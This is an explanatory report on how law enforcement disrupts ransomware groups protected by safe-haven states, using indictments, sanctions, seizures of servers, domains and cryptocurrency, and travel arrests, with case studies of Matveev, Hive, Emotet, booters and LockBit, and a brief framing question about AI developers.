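# Disrupting criminals in safe havens through takedowns, indictments, rewards and travel arrests, and whether it would work on AI developers

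## Criminal safe havens and what outside police can still reach

A safe haven for criminals is a country whose government, the protecting state, neither prosecutes nor hands over certain offenders on its soil. Russia is the leading example today because of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files, often after copying them, so that the attacker can demand payment. Police in other countries cannot go into Russia to arrest the attackers, so they seize servers and money within their reach, publish charges, offer rewards to informants, and wait for suspects to travel to a country that will arrest them. Any government that wanted to stop people from training a banned AI system under another state's protection would face the same difficulty.

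Mikhail Matveev, a Russian hacker who uses the name Wazawaka, has lived under this arrangement more openly than most. A New Jersey grand jury indicted (formally charged) him on six counts in December 2022, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Mikhail Pavlovich Matveev* (2022), which stayed secret until May 2023. Prosecutors tie him to three ransomware groups, LockBit, Babuk and Hive. According to the IRS's *Russian national charged with ransomware attacks against critical infrastructure* (2023), the groups' victims paid as much as $200 million and included hospitals, schools and the police department of Washington, D.C. On the day the charges became public, the US government also offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction and put him under sanctions, which freeze his assets and forbid others to pay or deal with him. The U.S. Department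 of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Ransomware Actor Complicit in Attacks on Police* (2023) describes Russia as a haven for ransomware actors and reports that Matveev himself had said the local authorities would tolerate his work as long as he stayed loyal.

None of this seems to have troubled him much. In The Record's *A Q&A with Wazawaka*, he predicted that the FBI's attention would not affect his work. He posted a picture of a T-shirt printed with his wanted poster (KrebsOnSecurity, 2024) and told TechCrunch that sanctions were good for his security (Dissent, 2023, *FBI most-wanted Russian hacker reveals why he burned his passport*). In January 2021, he had described the rule he lived by on a Russian-language crime forum: do no harm where you live, do not go abroad, and "Mother Russia will help you."

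The protection has conditions, though, and the protecting state can change them. In late 2024 Russian prosecutors charged a 32-year-old hacker with creating malicious software, and the state news agency RIA Novosti, citing anonymous sources, identified him as Matveev. The offence carries at most four years in prison, against more than twenty for the American charges. According to The Record's *Ransomware suspect Wazawaka reportedly arrested by Russia*, he reportedly paid two fines, lost a substantial amount of cryptocurrency and went free on bail. Intel 471, a firm that monitors criminal forums, thought the case might be a shakedown by local officials. Russia had also jailed an officer of its security service for taking bribes from hackers. *Take the bribe but watch your back* (Messieh, 2024) reads this as a sign of how much the Kremlin wants to keep its protection racket going. Russia does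 sometimes enforce its laws against ransomware, but it is a safe haven because it seldom enforces them against people whose victims are all abroad.

Russia's share of the world's ransomware is harder to establish than official statements suggest. The Treasury linked 75 percent of the incidents reported in the second half of 2021 to Russia, its proxies or people acting on its behalf. The CyberPeace Institute (2025), a Geneva organisation, examined 290 ransomware groups and found enough evidence to link 168 of them to a country. It linked 112 of those, or 67 percent, to Russia. But only 11 of the 112 links rest on court decisions, police operations or official attributions, while 74 rest on weak evidence such as the language of a ransom note or a habit of sparing victims in former Soviet states. Russia still clearly ranks first, since Iran comes next with 13 groups.

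### The limits on enforcement abroad

International law separates a state's power to make and apply law at home from its power to enforce that law abroad. The classic statement of this distinction is *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* (1927). In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction, but the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey. It held that international law does not in general forbid a state to try at home acts that took place abroad, but that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless custom or a treaty permits it. Lawyers have since narrowed the first rule, and most would now ask for some link between the prosecuting state and the crime, but the rule against exercising power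 in another state's territory still stands.

The link to the prosecuting country is easy to find in ransomware cases. A New Jersey grand jury can charge a man for what he typed in Russia because the damage occurred in New Jersey. But FBI agents cannot arrest him or search his flat in Russia without Russia's consent.

The rule is harder to apply to servers than to flats, because police who break into a criminal's server often do not know which country it is in. RUSI's *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive* says that a friendly state might well forgive such an intrusion, while a hostile one may see no difference between a police operation and a military one. If police know the server is in a friendly country, they can instead ask the local police to seize it under local law and share what is on it.

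Extradition, the legal surrender of a suspect by one state to another for trial, also depends on consent. One government sends a request, usually under a treaty. The other makes the arrest itself, its courts check that the request meets the legal conditions, and a minister usually makes the final decision. The conduct must almost always be a crime in both states, a condition called dual criminality. The offences can have different names, because courts look at what the person allegedly did.

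A US request to extradite Matveev would fail because Russia has no extradition treaty with the United States and does not extradite its nationals, as NetSec.News noted when the charges came out. The ban on extraditing nationals is the harder of the two to change, because it is in Article 61 of the Russian constitution, part of a chapter that parliament has no power to amend. Even a friendlier government in Moscow could not lawfully hand him over. Article 63 also forbids extraditing anyone for acts that Russia does not treat as crimes. This dual criminality requirement would not be an obstacle in Matveev's case, because Russia has its own offence of creating malicious software and has apparently charged him with it.

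A state can legitimately refuse to extradite its own citizens. Germany's constitution bars it too, with exceptions for other members of the European Union and for international courts. The state normally tries the citizen at home instead, so the bar creates a safe haven only when the state also refuses to prosecute.

The Russian constitution's bar on extradition also does not protect Russians who travel abroad. In May 2026 Japanese police detained a 28-year-old Russian, Vladimir K., who was on holiday in Osaka with his girlfriend, and in October Japan handed him over to Germany. German investigators suspect he was a developer for the ransomware group Qilin, according to The Insider's *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group* (2026). A state in Japan's position does not need jurisdiction over the crime, because it is using its own power of arrest on its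 own soil at another state's request. Dual criminality compares the law of the country that wants the suspect with the law of the country he is visiting. The two will nearly always agree on hacking and extortion, but they may not agree on conduct that few states have outlawed.

### How a ransomware business is organised

Few ransomware attacks are the work of one gang from start to finish. A core group writes the software, runs the servers behind it, and rents the software to affiliates, who attack victims with it and share the proceeds. Matveev described himself as an affiliate. He said he broke into victims' networks on his own, used Hive's program, and gave Hive 20 percent. The U.S. Department of Justice has charged Dmitry Khoroshev, whom it describes as a citizen and resident of Russia, as the leader of LockBit. He took the same cut of each ransom, according to New Lines Magazine's *The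 Story Behind a Russian Hacker’s Arrest in the US*.

An attack begins when the affiliate gets into a victim's network by hacking or by buying a stolen login. He copies the data, encrypts it, and leaves a note demanding money. The two sides then negotiate the price. If the victim does not pay, the group often names the victim and publishes the data on its leak site. Victims pay in cryptocurrency. Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so the criminals have to launder the money before they can safely spend it.

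Specialists sell services at nearly every step. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), drawing on a book by the journalists Renee Dudley and Daniel Golden, lists brokers who sell access to networks, suppliers who disguise the software from virus scanners, and "tumblers", which mix many people's bitcoins to hide where each came from. These tumblers gave discounts to gangs that used them regularly. The core group may still direct the work. In a case brought by the U.S. Department of Justice, an administrator of the Nefilim group encouraged an affiliate to target companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue.

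The leaders of the big groups tend to sit inside the haven. A good deal of the rest does not.

| Part of the business | Where it usually is | What outside police can do |
|---|---|---|
| Core developers and leaders | Mostly inside the haven | Name them, freeze what they own abroad, arrest them if they travel |
| Affiliates, access brokers, launderers | Inside and outside | Arrest those who live in or visit a cooperating state |
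| Attack servers, leak site, negotiation pages | On rented machines in many countries | Seize, copy or disable the machines |
| Ransom money | Starts with a victim abroad, passes through wallets and exchanges | Trace it, and freeze or seize it where an exchange cooperates |

The evidence on servers comes mainly from the CyberPeace Institute, which collected reports of the infrastructure that 24 groups used between early 2023 and early 2025. It found 1,157 internet addresses in 60 countries. More groups used servers in the United States, Germany and Russia than in any other country, and the three most popular hosting companies all had American headquarters. An American or German court order could therefore reach a surprising amount of Russian-linked crime. But most of these machines sent commands to hacked computers, and a criminal who loses one can rent another. The servers that hold a group's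 leak site, keys and accounts are far more useful to police, and the survey gives little idea of where those are.

The evidence that outside police can reach the criminals themselves consists of individual arrests. In Rome, Italian police arrested Aleksei Volkov of St Petersburg, who helped ransomware groups attack dozens of American targets. He was sentenced to 81 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Georgia extradited Deniss Zolotarjovs of Moscow, who was accused of extorting victims and laundering their payments, according to the department's *Member of Russian cybercrime group charged in Ohio*. Police have arrested members of LockBit in Israel, France, Britain and Canada. These arrests don't show what fraction of the criminals ever leave the haven, because they don't include anyone who stayed there.

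### What is left to act on

Equipment and money are the obvious targets, because police can go after both without having a suspect in custody. In a takedown, police seize or disable the servers, domains or accounts that a criminal service runs on. They can also recover ransoms. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, investigators got back about half of what it had paid.

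A less obvious target is reputation, which police can attack from anywhere by publishing what they know. Ransomware depends on strangers with false names trusting each other with large sums. Affiliates trust the core group to pay them their share, and victims trust the criminals to unlock the files and delete the copies once they pay. This trust is worth attacking because it is expensive to establish. When a user calling himself UNKNOWN launched the group REvil in 2019, he announced that he had deposited $1 million with a crime forum to show that he was serious.

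The division of labour also creates potential informants, because brokers, launderers and affiliates all know something about the people they deal with. Officials explained in The Record's *UK government urged to get on ‘forward foot’ with ransomware* that few programmers can write good encryption software, and that most of those who can work for several groups. One informant may therefore expose more than one gang, and a $10 million reward could persuade an underpaid accomplice to come forward.

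Outside police can still reach suspects who travel. The United States extradited three Russians in separate cybercrime cases between June and early September 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). Even so, Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* describes the detention of Russian hackers abroad as relatively rare these days. Three extraditions in a summer make travel a real risk for suspects, but the number is small compared with the 112 groups with links to Russia.

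### Punishment, interruption and deterrence

People who argue about whether these measures work often have different aims in mind: punishment, disruption or deterrence. To punish someone, police need to get the suspect into a courtroom for trial and sentencing. Disruption stops or slows a crime for a while, even if the criminals stay free. Britain's National Crime Agency defines a disruption as leaving a criminal organisation "unable to operate at usual levels of activity", and arrests are generally not the expected result. Deterrence persuades people who have not been caught that the work is no longer worth the risk. When Lindy Cameron, then head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told a parliamentary inquiry that the country would not arrest its way out of ransomware, she was giving up on punishment as a general solution, which leaves open how well police can disrupt and deter.

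The American case against Matveev has so far failed to punish him, because he has not appeared in an American court. The Treasury would reply that sanctions are meant to change behaviour, but Russian prosecutors accuse their defendant of writing new ransomware in January 2024, eight months after the sanctions. If they are right and the defendant is Matveev, the American measures did not stop him.

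Deterrence is harder to judge because it depends on how other criminals respond. An FBI official said in 2023 that he wanted the measures against Matveev to alarm cybercriminals worldwide. Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant told The Record that after a run of police operations in the second half of 2021, his firm saw criminals with families seriously considering whether to carry on, and attacks slowed. The fear wore off in 2022, when there were few major operations. This is one firm's impression, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 makes it hard to say what caused the slowdown, although Carmakal thinks it began before the invasion.

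The aims can also conflict. Secrecy helps with punishment, because a suspect who does not know he has been charged may travel somewhere he can be arrested, but deterrence requires publicity. American prosecutors kept Matveev's indictment sealed for about five months and then published it, which warned both other criminals and Matveev himself. Investigators may also delay interrupting a group so that they can keep watching it. The FBI had already got into REvil's servers when the group attacked Kaseya, a company that ran computer systems for more than 1,500 organisations, in July 2021, but it held back at the time to avoid revealing its access.

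## Seizing servers, domains and cryptocurrency

The effect of seizing a criminal's servers, web addresses or cryptocurrency depends on how easily he can replace them. He can set up a new web address in minutes for a few dollars, but he may never recover a year's earnings held in cryptocurrency.

### Finding and seizing a server

To seize a server, police first have to find it. An ordinary website is easy to trace, because public directories list the numerical address behind each name and the company that controls that address. Some criminals route visitors through a protection company such as Cloudflare, so that visitors see Cloudflare's address instead, but police can ask Cloudflare for the real one. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions a man whose arrest in 2018 began with an investigation into his Cloudflare service.

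Ransomware groups tend to hide better than that. Hive, one of the three groups in the charges against Matveev, ran its sites as hidden services on Tor, a network that passes traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers to conceal where it comes from. A hidden service isn't listed in the public directories. The owner's software generates its address, a string of characters ending in ".onion", from a cryptographic key. No company registers the address, so no company can redirect it. Police have to find the physical machine, and they can't work out its location from the address.

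The FBI traced servers used by Hive to Los Angeles. In an affidavit from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), an FBI agent states that Hive's administrators had leased the servers from an American hosting company, using three email addresses that the FBI associated with the group. The agent says evidence from earlier court orders led to this discovery, but does not describe that evidence.

Police then need a warrant, or the help of the local police if the machine is abroad. On 11 January 2023 American investigators used warrants from a court in Florida to copy two servers in Los Angeles and a smaller virtual one, while their Dutch partners searched two more in the Netherlands.

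The copies were forensic images, which reproduce everything on a machine. A hosting company can make them while the server keeps running. Copying first preserves the evidence and lets police work out what they need to switch off. One of the Los Angeles servers and both Dutch ones held the same Hive websites, so if police had seized only one of them, the others could have kept the sites online. The second Los Angeles server held the database behind the sites, including information on Hive's 250 affiliates.

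Two weeks later the FBI seized the Los Angeles servers. A court also allowed it to take control of Hive's Tor sites, as the US attorney general announced the next morning (Garland, in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks on the Disruption of Hive*). Police can take over a Tor site once they have its server, because the server normally stores the private key that controls the ".onion" address. Affiliates who tried to log in found a police notice.

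The last step is to notify victims, who often don't know that anyone has stolen from them. When a seized server holds millions of stolen passwords, police can't write to everyone, so they give the data to services where people can check whether their details have leaked. After an operation in November 2026 turned up the login details of 6.4 million victims, police shared them with one such service, the website Have I Been Pwned, and with the Dutch national cybersecurity centre (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*).

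### Redirecting a domain

A domain name is much easier to seize than a hidden service, because its owner depends on at least two companies: the registry, which keeps the master list for an ending such as ".com", and the registrar, which sells individual names to the public. Either one can change the entry that tells browsers which name server to ask for the site's numerical address. If police get that entry changed to their own name server, anyone who types the domain name arrives at a page that police control. This works even if the criminal's computer is still running in Moscow and police don't know where it is.

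Whether a domain can be seized therefore depends on where its registry and registrar are. Verisign, the registry for ".com" and ".net", is in Virginia. An American court can even reach Tonga's ".to", because the company that manages it is in California. The method fails when the registry and the registrar are both in the protecting state, or in another country that ignores the request. Delays can also occur between friendly countries. Piscitello (2012), in *Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns*, warns that a company may delay acting on a foreign order because it cannot verify that the order is genuine.

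According to Piscitello, a court can order the company to make the name stop working, send visitors to a notice, or send them to a working server that police or their partners run. The third option is the most powerful because infected computers that contact the old address for instructions will then connect to that server. Deleting the name is a poor choice because anyone, including the criminal, can then register it again.

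Under American law, a domain is property that the government can seize if there is probable cause to believe that someone used it to commit a crime. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Seizure Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023) describes how the FBI gathered evidence against booters, websites that sell attacks which flood a chosen target with traffic. FBI staff opened accounts on each site, paid for a plan in cryptocurrency, usually $10 to $30, and attacked computers in Los Angeles whose owners had agreed to the test. Some of the attacks were strong enough to cut the FBI's own connection to the target. The FBI also asked the court not to warn the sites' owners, who might otherwise have moved their business to countries beyond the reach of American police.

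### Taking cryptocurrency

No company can reverse a bitcoin payment. Bitcoin's public ledger assigns every coin to an address, and only someone with that address's private key, a long secret number, can send the coins elsewhere. To seize them, police have to get the key or find a company that holds it.

Police can find a private key on a seized server or laptop, or get it from a suspect or an informant. They then quickly send the coins to an address they control, because anyone else with a copy of the key could move them first. The FBI used a private key to recover part of the Colonial Pipeline ransom.

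The other route goes through an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The exchange usually holds the keys to the coins customers leave with it, so a court in its country can order it to freeze an account and hand over the balance. Investigators follow the ransom through the public ledger until it reaches an exchange that will cooperate. Criminals use tumblers to break this trail, or avoid exchanges that answer to Western courts.

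Neither route requires an arrest. In 2021 American authorities seized $6.1 million traced to Yevgeniy Polyanin, a Russian charged in connection with REvil (Vorndran, 2021). But cryptocurrency is as hard to seize as its owner is to arrest if he lives in Russia and keeps his own keys on a device at home.

Police announcements do not always distinguish seizures from weaker measures. In June 2026, Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced an operation against several malware networks and put the criminal cryptocurrency involved at more than €41 million. According to Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026), which carried the announcement, police had "identified, flagged, and thereby restricted" this money. Flagging warns exchanges to refuse the coins, which makes them hard to spend, but unlike a seizure it can leave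 the criminal holding the keys.

### Secret access to Hive

The FBI had access to the Hive group's database under search warrants from July 2022, months before it seized anything. Hive's program created a separate decryption key for each victim, and the FBI took these keys and gave them to victims, sometimes within hours of an attack. It helped 336 victims this way in six months. If an affiliate had broken in but not yet locked the files, the FBI could use a digital fingerprint of Hive's program to help the victim find and remove it. The FBI also gave more than 1,000 keys to earlier victims, according to Axios' *FBI shuts down servers, website tied to notorious ransomware gang* (2023).

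Officials estimated that this saved victims about $130 million, including $5 million demanded from a Texas school district, $3 million from a Louisiana hospital and $10 million from a food company. The total is the sum of Hive's demands (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023), so it is probably more than victims would have paid. Victims usually bargain, and some refuse to pay. Hive collected a little over $100 million in its first year, or about $50 million every six months. Unless its business had grown enormously, 336 victims would not have paid $130 million in half a year. The true saving could still easily be tens of millions of dollars.

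The FBI also learned from its secret access to Hive how many ransomware attacks it normally misses. In Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023), the bureau's director, Christopher Wray, estimated that only about 20 percent of Hive's victims had contacted the police during the operation.

While the FBI waited, Hive went on attacking people. It encrypted a victim in California on 30 December 2022 and another in Florida on 10 January 2023. A free key unlocks a victim's files, but it does not recover the copies that the affiliate has already stolen and can still publish. If the FBI had seized the servers immediately, in July 2022, it would have lost its supply of keys, and Hive might have been running again on other servers within weeks. The FBI's choice looks right on these facts, because it could help most victims while it watched. It had no such way to help most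 of Kaseya's customers when it held back during the REvil attack of 2021.

### Taking control of Emotet

Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that take orders from a criminal's servers. It spread through email attachments such as fake invoices, and its owners sold access to the infected machines to other criminals, including ransomware groups. It ran on several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Seizing a few would have achieved little, because the infected computers could have taken orders from the rest.

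In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the Emotet network through its own update system. Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021) reports that they got into an overseas server that sent out new versions of the program and used it to distribute a file that made infected computers report to police servers. Investigators had counted 1.6 million infected computers over the previous nine months or so, about 45,000 of them in the United States.

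The takeover was incomplete. In a February affidavit (U.S. Department of Justice, 2021), an FBI agent noted that thousands of American computers had still not received the police file, and asked a court for permission to search them remotely. Under American procedure, one judge can authorise such a search of damaged computers in many districts at once. On 25 April, police used their control of the network to uninstall Emotet from infected machines everywhere. This made the operation unusually thorough, but also unusually intrusive, because police were altering software on victims' computers.

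Emotet came back even though its operators had lost their infected computers. On 15 November 2021 Brad Duncan, a security researcher, saw new Emotet emails (Duncan, 2021, *Emotet Returns*). Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues found that machines already infected with another botnet, TrickBot, had begun to install Emotet. TrickBot still had many infected computers and had itself survived an attempt to disrupt it in October 2020.

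The revived network was much smaller. Researchers at the telecoms company Lumen counted about 130,000 infected computers after the return, 8 percent of the earlier figure, The Hacker News reported. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different lengths of time. Emotet went quiet in July 2022 and resumed in November, sending hundreds of thousands of malicious emails a day (ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus*). Police therefore kept Emotet offline for almost ten months and weakened it for a period after that, but they could not keep it away while its operators still had the program and a partner to spread it.

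### Operation Endgame

Police have since tried to disrupt several of these services at once, so that criminals have fewer partners to turn to. Operation Endgame, a Europol-coordinated effort that began in 2024, targets the programs that get ransomware groups into their victims' networks. In June 2026, police and companies including Microsoft took action against 326 servers and 142 domains used by three such programs, SocGholish, Amadey and StealC, and recovered 27 million stolen logins.

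In the November 2026 operation, police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains. Most of the domains belonged to Gootloader, which criminals spread by planting fake legal documents on hacked websites. Police cleaned 681 of those sites. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers and contributed to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, with losses of about $28.8 million since 2018.

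StealC, which steals passwords, was a target both times. Five months after the June operation, police found another 102 of its servers to take down. Either they had missed these in June or StealC's operators had rented new ones. The number of servers seized is therefore a poor measure of how much damage an operation does. A better measure is what happens to the crime afterwards, and the best evidence on that comes from booters.

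### What happened when police seized the booters

Booters are popular with teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating, and prosecutors charged six people. The FBI seized 13 more domains in May 2023. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) joined in by setting up fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

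Vu and colleagues measured what happened after the seizures. Some of them had helped police monitor and rank the booters beforehand, so they were not disinterested, but this also gave them unusually good data. They hosted the page that appeared on the seized domains and logged 20.7 million requests to it. They used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb for the sites' traffic before the seizures and for traffic to the new domains that replaced them. They also collected 1,704 posts from a hacking forum and 34,438 messages from booters' channels on the messaging app Telegram.

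Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of the 11 had already lost a domain in December.

Most of their customers stayed away after the first wave. The seized domains had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day in total, while their replacements settled at around 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80 to 90 percent, although the loss calculated from these rounded figures is slightly smaller. The second wave cut visits to the replacements by another 70 percent, but this time traffic recovered within two weeks.

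To find out whether attacks fell, the researchers used four counts covering July 2021 to June 2023. Two came from decoy servers. A booter typically forges the victim's address as the sender of small requests to badly configured servers, which send the victim replies up to 100 times larger. The decoys imitate these servers and record who is under attack. The other two counts came from Netscout, a company that protects networks, and from the totals that booters advertise on their websites.

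| Source of the count | Attacks a week before the first wave | Attacks a week after it | Fall once season and trend are allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, attacks of the type booters favour | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

The last column converts the statistical model's coefficients into percentages. Vu and colleagues summarise the fall in attacks as 20 to 40 percent. All four falls are statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. For Hopscotch, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is about 3 to 62 percent. Netscout also recorded fewer attacks of other types, but that change was not significant. The second wave had no significant effect on any of the four counts.

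The timing of the first wave is a more serious problem. Police like to act just before Christmas, when gamers have free time, but attacks sometimes fall then anyway. In the Hopscotch data, the model gives a fall of 37 percent for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, almost as large as the fall a year later. In the Netscout data, the 2021 fall was slightly larger than the 2022 one. The AmpPot data and the booters' own totals show no significant fall in 2021, so the takedown probably had some effect. But Vu and colleagues are right to treat their estimate as an upper limit. Even by that estimate, the effect was over within about six weeks, roughly as long as after a 2018 takedown of only 15 domains.

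### Why the sites returned and the customers did not

A domain seizure takes only a site's name. The operator still has his software and customer database, and he can point a new domain at the same server. On the day police announced the December seizures, an operator who called himself Forky linked to a news story about them and said he was already buying new domains. About ten hours later he was back online and told customers to use their old passwords. Many of the FBI staff's old logins also still worked when they tried them on the returning sites. Operators got faster with practice. The median time between registering a new domain and having a working site on it fell from eight hours in the first wave to two in the second.

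Customers had a harder time. Anyone who typed the old address got a police notice, and the new address was easy to miss unless they followed the booter's Telegram channel. Booters had largely vanished from search results, and the main directory of booters closed voluntarily after the first wave. About three-quarters of the internet addresses that visited the seized domains went to only one of them, so most visitors may not have known another booter to try. Others were probably frightened off. The visitors were mostly casual users who took few precautions. Only about 2 percent of visits came through public proxies, which hide the visitor's address, and none came through Tor. The study cannot separate users who were scared off from those who could not find a working booter.

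Attacks still recovered because demand for them remained. The two largest booters, which by their own figures carried out more than half of all attacks, survived both waves, and new small ones opened. The takedowns must have displaced some customers to other booters.

Deterring customers directly may be cheaper than seizing domains. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that using one was a crime. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while they kept rising elsewhere, though the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. By comparison, the effect of seizing 49 domains lasted six weeks.

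Losing a domain does less harm to a ransomware group than to a booter. A booter needs thousands of casual customers to find its website, while a ransomware group needs perhaps a few hundred professional affiliates, who can get a new ".onion" address in a private message. But affiliates need to trust the group, and when police seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, they also set out to destroy that trust.

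## The 2024 LockBit takedown and what followed

LockBit was the world's largest ransomware group when police seized its servers in February 2024. It started as ABCD in September 2019 and was advertising on Russian-language crime forums by January 2020. The National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos* attributes 25 percent of ransomware attacks in the year before the seizure to LockBit. Security vendors, which use their own counting methods, report similar figures. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* gives 25 to 33 percent of attacks in 2023, and Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) gives 20 to 30 percent of the victims named on leak sites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and U.K. Disrupt LockBit Ransomware Variant*, the group had attacked more than 2,000 victims and collected over $120 million in ransoms.

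### Operation Cronos

The police campaign against LockBit, Operation Cronos, took almost two years to prepare. In April 2022, France asked Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors in different countries work together, to open a case (Eurojust, 2024). The NCA led the investigation, with the FBI and police from eight other countries. The NCA secretly got into LockBit's network and copied its data. LockBit's administrator, known only as LockBitSupp, later blamed the breach on a flaw in PHP, a programming language used for websites. Other criminals pointed out that the flaw was more than six months old and that his new site still used PHP.

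At about 8 p.m. London time on 19 February 2024, several of LockBit's Tor sites stopped working. An hour later they came back with a notice that the National Crime Agency (NCA) controlled them. The NCA's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* announced the next day that police had the system affiliates used to build and run attacks, the leak site, the program's source code and more than 1,000 decryption keys. Affiliates who logged in found a personalised message that police had taken over and might contact them.

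The NCA then used LockBit's leak site for a week. LockBit had listed victims there beside a countdown to the publication of their files. The NCA kept the layout and the countdowns but filled the site with its own material: two arrests in Poland and Ukraine, American charges against two more Russians, screenshots from inside LockBit's systems, a list of affiliates' usernames, and offers of help for victims. On the first day, the NCA's director-general, Graeme Biggar, called LockBit "effectively redundant", according to Free Malaysia Today's *International operation smashes world’s most harmful cyber crime group* (2024). LockBitSupp had new sites running by 24 February.

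The police used one countdown to promise information about who LockBitSupp was. He had once offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him, and he now doubled the offer. When the countdown ended, the police gave no name and only hinted that he had been talking to them. Many criminals found this an anticlimax. On 7 May, Britain, the United States and Australia identified him as Dmitry Khoroshev and imposed sanctions on him. The United States also published charges against him and offered a reward of up to $10 million.

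Police brought the leak site back again at the end of September 2024, according to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*, and on 1 October they used it to announce four arrests. A suspected LockBit developer was arrested at France's request while he was on holiday. British police arrested two people over their links to an affiliate. Spanish police arrested an administrator of a "bulletproof" hosting service, one that shields criminal customers from complaints and police requests, and seized nine servers. Police had made at least three of the arrests in August, according to Candid.Technology's *LockBit suffers financial sanctions and four arrests as part of Operation Cronos* (2024).

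The October announcements also identified a man with strong links to Evil Corp, another Russian cybercrime group, as a major LockBit affiliate. LockBit had claimed that the two groups did not work together, according to Albanian Daily News' *LockBit Power Cut*.

### What police seized in February 2024

The published server totals for the February operation differ, mostly because the agencies counted different things. The NCA reported taking down 28 servers that belonged to affiliates. It separately listed the StealBit servers that police seized in three countries. StealBit is a tool for copying victims' data. Eurojust reported 34 servers in eight countries, in an action that included LockBit's main platform. The 28 are therefore probably among the 34, and the other six probably ran StealBit and LockBit's own sites, although neither announcement gives a breakdown.

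Both agencies say that police froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, which falls short of seizing the money.

The largest number, 14,000 accounts, is the least impressive, because police only asked someone else to close them. Europol said that police had "identified and referred for removal" these accounts, according to OCCRP's *International Operation Targets Notorious LockBit Ransomware Group* (2024). *LockBit Ransomware Disrupted* (Riehle, 2024) describes the same accounts as closed, and other summaries list them among the things police seized. They cannot have been affiliates' accounts on LockBit's system, because LockBit had only 194 affiliates.

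### Why police attacked LockBit's reputation

Ransomware groups compete for affiliates, the hackers who break into companies' networks, because an affiliate can use any of several groups' ransomware. LockBit attracted affiliates mainly by letting them collect the ransom directly from the victim and then pass on LockBit's share. In many other groups, the core group receives the money first and can cheat the affiliate. But only LockBitSupp could supply the program that unlocked a victim's files, so affiliates still could not keep their promises to victims without him.

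Affiliates also leave quickly when a group looks unsafe. In December 2023, two months before the LockBit takedown, a police operation knocked out the sites of ALPHV, a rival group, and LockBitSupp invited ALPHV's affiliates to join him. Trend Micro found that 20 affiliates registered with LockBit that month, about twice the monthly average for the previous year and a half.

RUSI's *Measuring Offensive Cyber Effects with Brand Monitoring* gives another reason to attack the brand. A ransomware group's members come and go, so removing particular people may achieve little, but they all rely on the group's name. CyberScoop describes the operation as partly psychological.

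Police found plenty to publish in LockBit's own records. The group promised to delete stolen files once a victim paid, but investigators found data from paying victims still on its systems. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* later reported that LockBit did not routinely delete such data. Some victims paid for decryption programs that did not work and then got no help from LockBit or the affiliate.

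LockBitSupp apologised for an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022 and said he had expelled the affiliate responsible. But the affiliate stayed until the seizure, built another 127 attacks and received several ransoms.

Would-be affiliates also had reason to be wary. Of the 194 people who had joined, up to 114 had paid thousands to do so but never received a ransom. The NCA pointed out that police would now be looking for these people anyway.

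Unlike the other messages, the police's hint that LockBitSupp had talked to them came with no evidence that other criminals could check. Even so, within an hour people on Telegram were passing on a rumour that he was an informant.

The NCA allowed Max Smeets, a researcher, to study the seized data under supervision, and he used it to test whether paying a ransom keeps a company out of the news. He compared press coverage of 100 companies that had paid with coverage of 100 that had refused, and found that those that paid were more likely to be written about, according to Computer Weekly. This does not show that paying causes publicity, because companies may be more likely to pay after a serious attack, and journalists are more likely to write about one. But it gives victims little reason to believe that paying will keep them out of the news.

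### How badly LockBit was damaged in 2024

The crime forums XSS and Exploit banned LockBitSupp shortly before the takedown, so the takedown did not cause the bans. XSS acted after a dispute between him and another user. The bans made the takedown more damaging because he could no longer use two of the most important forums to reassure his affiliates. He could still use RAMP, a smaller forum, but an access broker soon filed a claim against him there for money lost in the disruption. Another broker refused to deal with anyone from LockBit.

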